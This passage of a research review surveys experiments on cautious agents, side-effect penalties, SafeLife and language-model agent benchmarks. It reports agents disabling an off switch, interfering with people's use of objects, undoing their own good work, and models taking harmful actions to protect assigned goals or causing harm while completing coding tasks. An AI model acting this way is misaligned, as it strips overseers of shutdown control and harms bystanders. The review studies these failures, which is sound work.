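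Luo and Ma tested their method on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the highest rewards lie close to the point of failure. Their method had no failures in any of four runs per task, while earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe attempts even on the simple pendulum. The safety came with lower reward in both cart tasks, where an ordinary algorithm, SAC, earned the most.

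These agents avoided disasters they had never experienced, so learned caution doesn't always require repeated failure. But people gave them a safe policy to start from, defined the unsafe states, and required the algorithm to stay inside the region certified as safe. The tasks were also small, with states described by only two to four numbers. Luo and Ma say learning a sufficiently accurate model is much harder in larger environments.

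Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, gave their agent less guidance. They designed it to estimate how uncertain it was about the reward in a new situation and to choose a policy that holds up under that uncertainty, but they didn't tell it which actions were cautious. It still behaved cautiously in a series of tasks where the careful action became less and less obvious.

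The experiments show that agents can learn caution from repeated failure, though they may forget it or fail to apply it elsewhere. Designers can also impose caution with penalties, constraints and shields, and a good model lets an agent apply it before the first accident. None of the experiments shows an agent reasoning, without designers requiring caution, that it should hold back because of what it doesn't know.

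Language-model agents may be better candidates for this, because they learn about many dangers from text. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) tested agents that work in a computer terminal by changing their environment so that strategies that used to work no longer did. The tasks remained solvable, but performance fell substantially, and agents that were good at the original tasks weren't reliably good at adapting. To succeed, agents had to notice the change, diagnose it and revise their plan. The study measured task completion, not whether agents that notice something unfamiliar also become more careful about steps they can't undo.

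## Do trained agents spare what their objective leaves out?

In most of these experiments, a fall or a crash reduced the agent's reward or ended its episode, so training gave it some reason to be careful. An agent gets no such signal when it destroys something its objective omits. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built several small tasks to study this problem. In each one, the agent receives a reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers actually want. They point out that an agent has an incentive to overcome any weakness that lowers its reward, but no incentive to correct a fault in the reward itself.

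### A box in the corner

In one task, a box blocks the agent's direct path to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The hidden score also subtracts 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can get it out. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the task and gives the scores for the two main routes.

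| Route | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take two more steps and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high visible reward regardless of whether the box could be moved back. The short route gains 2 points of reward and loses 8 points of hidden score, but an agent that doesn't receive the hidden score would take that route to save even a single step. The researchers had tuned both algorithms to do well on the visible reward, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the result.

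Such episodes also don't end when the agent makes a mistake, so the ending gives it no warning. In a similar task in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), a vase can fall off a conveyor belt, and the episode continues after it breaks. This makes the task harder to learn than one where a mistake ends the episode.

### Penalties for closing off options

The designers could add the box to the reward, but they can't list everything an agent might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a general penalty instead. They compare the state x that follows the agent's action with a baseline state b, and give the agent

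r(s, a) − β · d(x; b)

where r is the task reward, d measures how far x departs from the baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The simplest measure depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, much like Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return. This fails in the box task. After pushing the box sideways, the agent can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. For the same reason, an agent that has already broken one vase would get no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

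Krakovna and colleagues therefore measure relative reachability, which is how much harder it has become to reach states in general:

d(x; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

In a deterministic world, R(x; y) is γᴺ if the agent needs N steps to get from x to y, and 0 if it can't get there. Suppose there are 100 states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline, 90 after pushing the box sideways and 20 after pushing it into the corner. If we ignore travel time, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.8. The agent loses 2 points by taking the detour, so if it is penalized only once, it takes the detour when β is above about 2.9 (0.7β > 2). In the experiments, agents penalized with this measure took the safe route. However, the researchers chose β by looking at the hidden score, which designers don't have in practice.

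Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with a set of auxiliary rewards. The agent doesn't pursue these, but it pays for changing its ability to earn them. Its reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s.

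Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects in these small grids. As with the vase in the power-seeking theorems, almost every random reward function depends on the box, even though the agent's real objective doesn't. The designers therefore don't have to know what they left out of the objective, as long as the state description includes it.

The formula uses absolute differences, so the agent is also penalized for increasing its abilities. This matters if people are about to switch the agent off, because disabling the switch would give it the ability to earn every auxiliary reward. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that, and in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the version that penalized only losses disabled the switch. The full version, which used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, left the switch alone and also got the best outcome in all four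 other tasks. A version without a model still disabled the switch, because it compared only the next step and missed most of the effect.

Both penalties measure what the agent could still do, which may differ from what people could still do. If the pumping agent fenced off the marsh and kept the key, it would lose few of its own options, but the villagers would lose access to the marsh.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar incentive from a different starting point. People care about side effects, they argue, partly because they may want the agent to do something else afterward. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could complete an unknown second task:

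β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Each future task i is to reach some goal state. F(i) is the task's probability, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. Requiring the agent to be able to return to its starting state is the special case where that return is the only future task.

### How caution turns into interference

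An agent that values future options may try to stop other people from using them up. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tasks, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the agent can never again reach a state with sushi. In the 2018 experiments, agents that compared the present with the starting state took the dish off the belt. In Turner and colleagues' version of this test, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person.

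The 2020 paper shows how strong this incentive can be with a two-state example. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't return. The agent prevents the change unless the future task at state 1 is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the one at state 0, which is 100 times when γ is 0.99. An agent designed to avoid irreversible change can therefore become more intrusive than one that ignores irreversibility. In the village, it might stop people from cutting reeds in the marsh.

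The researchers tried three baselines, each with its own drawback:

- The starting state leads to interference, because the agent treats every natural or human change as damage.
- The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted avoids this but can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In a task where the agent earned reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, it collected the reward and put the vase back to break, as would have happened without it.
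- The state after doing nothing for only the latest step removes that incentive. But for an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so it would pay no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Krakovna and colleagues preferred the latest-step baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted, because the latest-step baseline misses some delayed damage. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so under the latest-step baseline the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

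The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode in the 2020 experiments. In the last task, the agent collects two coins, with two boxes in the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Coins and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
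| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The exact method ran out of memory when the researchers added a third coin and box, so only the less reliable neural network could handle even that small increase.

### Fragile patterns in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) moved these tests to a larger world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect its reward but are often in the way and easy to destroy. SafeLife measures the damage by comparing the final board with how it would have looked without the agent.

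The agents were trained with PPO and received a simple penalty, λ, for each cell that differed from its starting state. Each agent played each of 100 test levels ten times. Some levels had "spawners", which keep producing yellow patterns at random. Damage is given as a percentage of the most damage possible.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
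| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% | |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% | |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% | |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% | |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% | |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% | |
| Remove patterns near spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |

Without a penalty, the agents did substantial damage but left most of the green patterns intact. This is milder than the outcome in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where omitted variables fall to their lower bounds. One likely reason is that preserving a green pattern conflicts with the agent's task only when the pattern is in the way.

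Early in training, damage fell by 30–50% as the agents stopped wandering and concentrated on their goals. After that, they kept getting better at the task without becoming safer. In other levels, where the agent only had to reach an exit, it was easier to walk through fragile green patterns than through yellow ones, which would have grown back. There, agents trained without a penalty did 62% of the possible damage to the green patterns.

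The penalty reduced damage in still environments, but the near-perfect safety in the table's last row came from an agent that did almost nothing. Near spawners, a mild penalty caused the interference seen in the sushi task. The agent destroyed new yellow patterns to return the board to its starting state, which raised the damage to them from 9% to 91%. An agent that leaves the yellow patterns alone still scores about 10% on this measure.

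Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had more success in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They tested the attainable utility preservation penalty on four SafeLife tasks, using only one randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss of efficiency. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows a level where an agent with the ordinary reward destroys green cells on its way to the goal, while one with the penalty leaves them intact. So a general penalty can protect something its designers never named, but they still have to add the penalty.

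### Coding agents that finish the job

Agents built on language models have usually learned from human text and further training before they get a task. The instruction is like the visible reward in the box task, because it specifies a result but omits most of what the user cares about.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for what it calls harmful success, in which an agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended harm along the way. Frontier agents averaged over 95.1% on task accuracy but only 37.0% on safe success, so on more than half of the tasks they completed the request but caused harm. The benchmark was curated to expose such cases, so these figures don't estimate how often coding agents cause harm in everyday work. Unintended harm may also be reversible. But the gap is strong evidence that being good at a task doesn't by itself make an agent careful about side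 effects.

The harm can also build up gradually. *AgentHazard* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through terminals, browsers and file systems. Each step may look acceptable even though the sequence ends in destroyed data or an unauthorized operation. Asking a person to approve each action therefore offers limited protection, because no single action may make the damage obvious.

These results don't show whether an agent foresaw the harm and went ahead or never noticed it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) helps separate these possibilities by giving a model a choice between a harmful action and a harmless alternative, and varying how hard the harmful action is to find. In the easiest condition, a note points it out. In the next, the model has to infer it from the same facts, and in the hardest, it must also open the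 messages that contain those facts. A model that behaves well only in the hardest condition may not have noticed the harmful option.

### Balancing several needs

In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's BioBlue experiments, small language models began to maximize quantities they should have kept near a target. These experiments test a different kind of neglect, because the models' rewards included every quantity that mattered. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini went through four 100-step simulations, ten times each. At every step, they saw the full history and a separate score for each objective.

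| Simulation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Claude took too much and GPT too little |
| Keep one quantity near a target | both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | both models sometimes pushed one far past its target |
| Divide up to 10 units a step between two goals, with diminishing returns | both models tended to put everything into one goal |

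Pihlakas and Kuriakose published annotated examples and raw logs instead of overall failure rates, though they note that some runs went well from start to finish.

The instructions for the first simulation warned that no more potatoes would grow if the model took them all, though in fact at least one always grew back. Claude harvested greedily enough to slow the regrowth but did not exhaust the crop. This looks like a little caution about an irreversible loss, but that loss would have reduced the model's own reward.

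The failures lowered the agents' reward, even though they look like runaway optimization. In one run of the last simulation, Claude put all 10 units into the first goal at almost every step from the eleventh onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its harvests earned about 254 points over the whole run, while an even split would have earned about 337. It also lost 460 points to the imbalance penalty on the last step alone. In a run with two targets, GPT-4o mini ended with one quantity 10,978 above its target of 100. It lost about 110,000 points for this on the final step, while its largest single helping had earned 325.

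An optimizer of the stated reward wouldn't do this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a habit of maximizing when uncertain, training that adds up separate goals too simply, and a gradual drift in the model's internal state. Another is that a model may start continuing the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following its instructions. The log of the GPT run fits this last explanation well. Starting at step 31, the model's helpings rose from 15 to 325 in increments of five, with a few interruptions, as if it were completing a number sequence. A model that loses track of its task in this way can still do as much damage as one that maximizes on purpose.

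*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment. Models made more mistakes when the history in their context contained more errors, and larger models did too. But earlier mistakes didn't affect models that reason before answering. One of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the test task. The BioBlue failures may therefore be much rarer in current reasoning models.

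Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models didn't need the history to do well, so a simple test is to show them only the current quantities. If the failures disappear, pattern continuation is the likely cause. If they remain, the models may be treating a bounded goal as something to maximize.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in a post about the experiments that the models performed markedly better when told that balancing the goals was beneficial. But occasional runs still failed. In one, GPT-4o mini began with an even split and was putting everything into one goal by the sixth step.

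### Where restraint might come from

Language-model agents sometimes hold back, as the 37.0% of safe successes shows. According to *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a capable agent would work out for itself that it should avoid irreversible steps in a world it doesn't fully understand. Language models may instead have learned this caution from human examples and explicit rules.

The two explanations make different predictions about omitted variables. An agent that is careful only for the sake of its task has no reason to spare something that can't affect the task. If a coding agent refuses to delete a stranger's photographs that could never help or hinder its work, its training has probably given it some concern for them, even though its instruction doesn't mention them. This restraint doesn't contradict Russell, because his claim is about variables that the objective leaves out, and the objective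 includes what the agent has learned to care about.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that training data affects such dispositions. It compares versions of an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on different shares of harmful data. When all the data was harmful and the model answered without reasoning, the rate of aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 40 percentage points.

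Reasoning also raised the rate. In the version with no harmful data, it was 84% without reasoning and 97% with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. With entirely harmful data, the fall was 40 points without reasoning and 17 points with the same amount. This gives the first explanation some support, since models that reason for longer give better answers. But a model may use its reasoning to recall what people taught it, and the data still had a large effect, at 17 points. The test also measured answers about self-interest and oversight, not what an agent does when it could destroy something.

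*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a similar doubt about language models' environmental decisions. The models have generally had some training in environmental ethics and protect living things in obvious dilemmas, but they may not do so under a quota, a threat to decommission them, or an order to treat one metric as the sole objective. That order comes close to Russell's case because it tells the model to ignore every variable but one.

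Several comparisons could help to separate the explanations.

| Comparison | If the agent is careful for the sake of its task | If it learned care from people |
|---|---|---|
| The same irreversible step threatens the task in one version and only a bystander in the other | holds back only in the first | holds back in both, if both resemble cases it knows |
| The agent can restore everything its task needs from a backup, but a bystander's loss is permanent | goes ahead | may still hold back |
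| The thing at risk is unfamiliar but might be useful to the task | holds back | may go ahead |
| Further training rewards carelessness towards bystanders but not towards the task | remains as careful as before | becomes less careful |

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* already has suitable materials for the third comparison. It pairs five of Leike and colleagues' grid tasks with written scenarios, such as a database migration and a software deployment, that contain the same dangers. The descriptions of the grids don't mention safety. If an agent protects the database but pushes the box into the corner, even though it understands what both actions do, it has probably learned that databases are precious, not that irreversible steps are risky.

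People's writing also contains general advice to be careful with things that can't be undone, and a model could apply that advice to an unfamiliar box, so changing the test alone can't settle the question. Researchers would have to train models of several sizes with and without human examples of restraint, and see whether the larger ones become careful even without those examples. They would also have to follow each run to the end, because in the tests of models protecting their assigned goals, a model sometimes attempted the harmful action early on and then refused.
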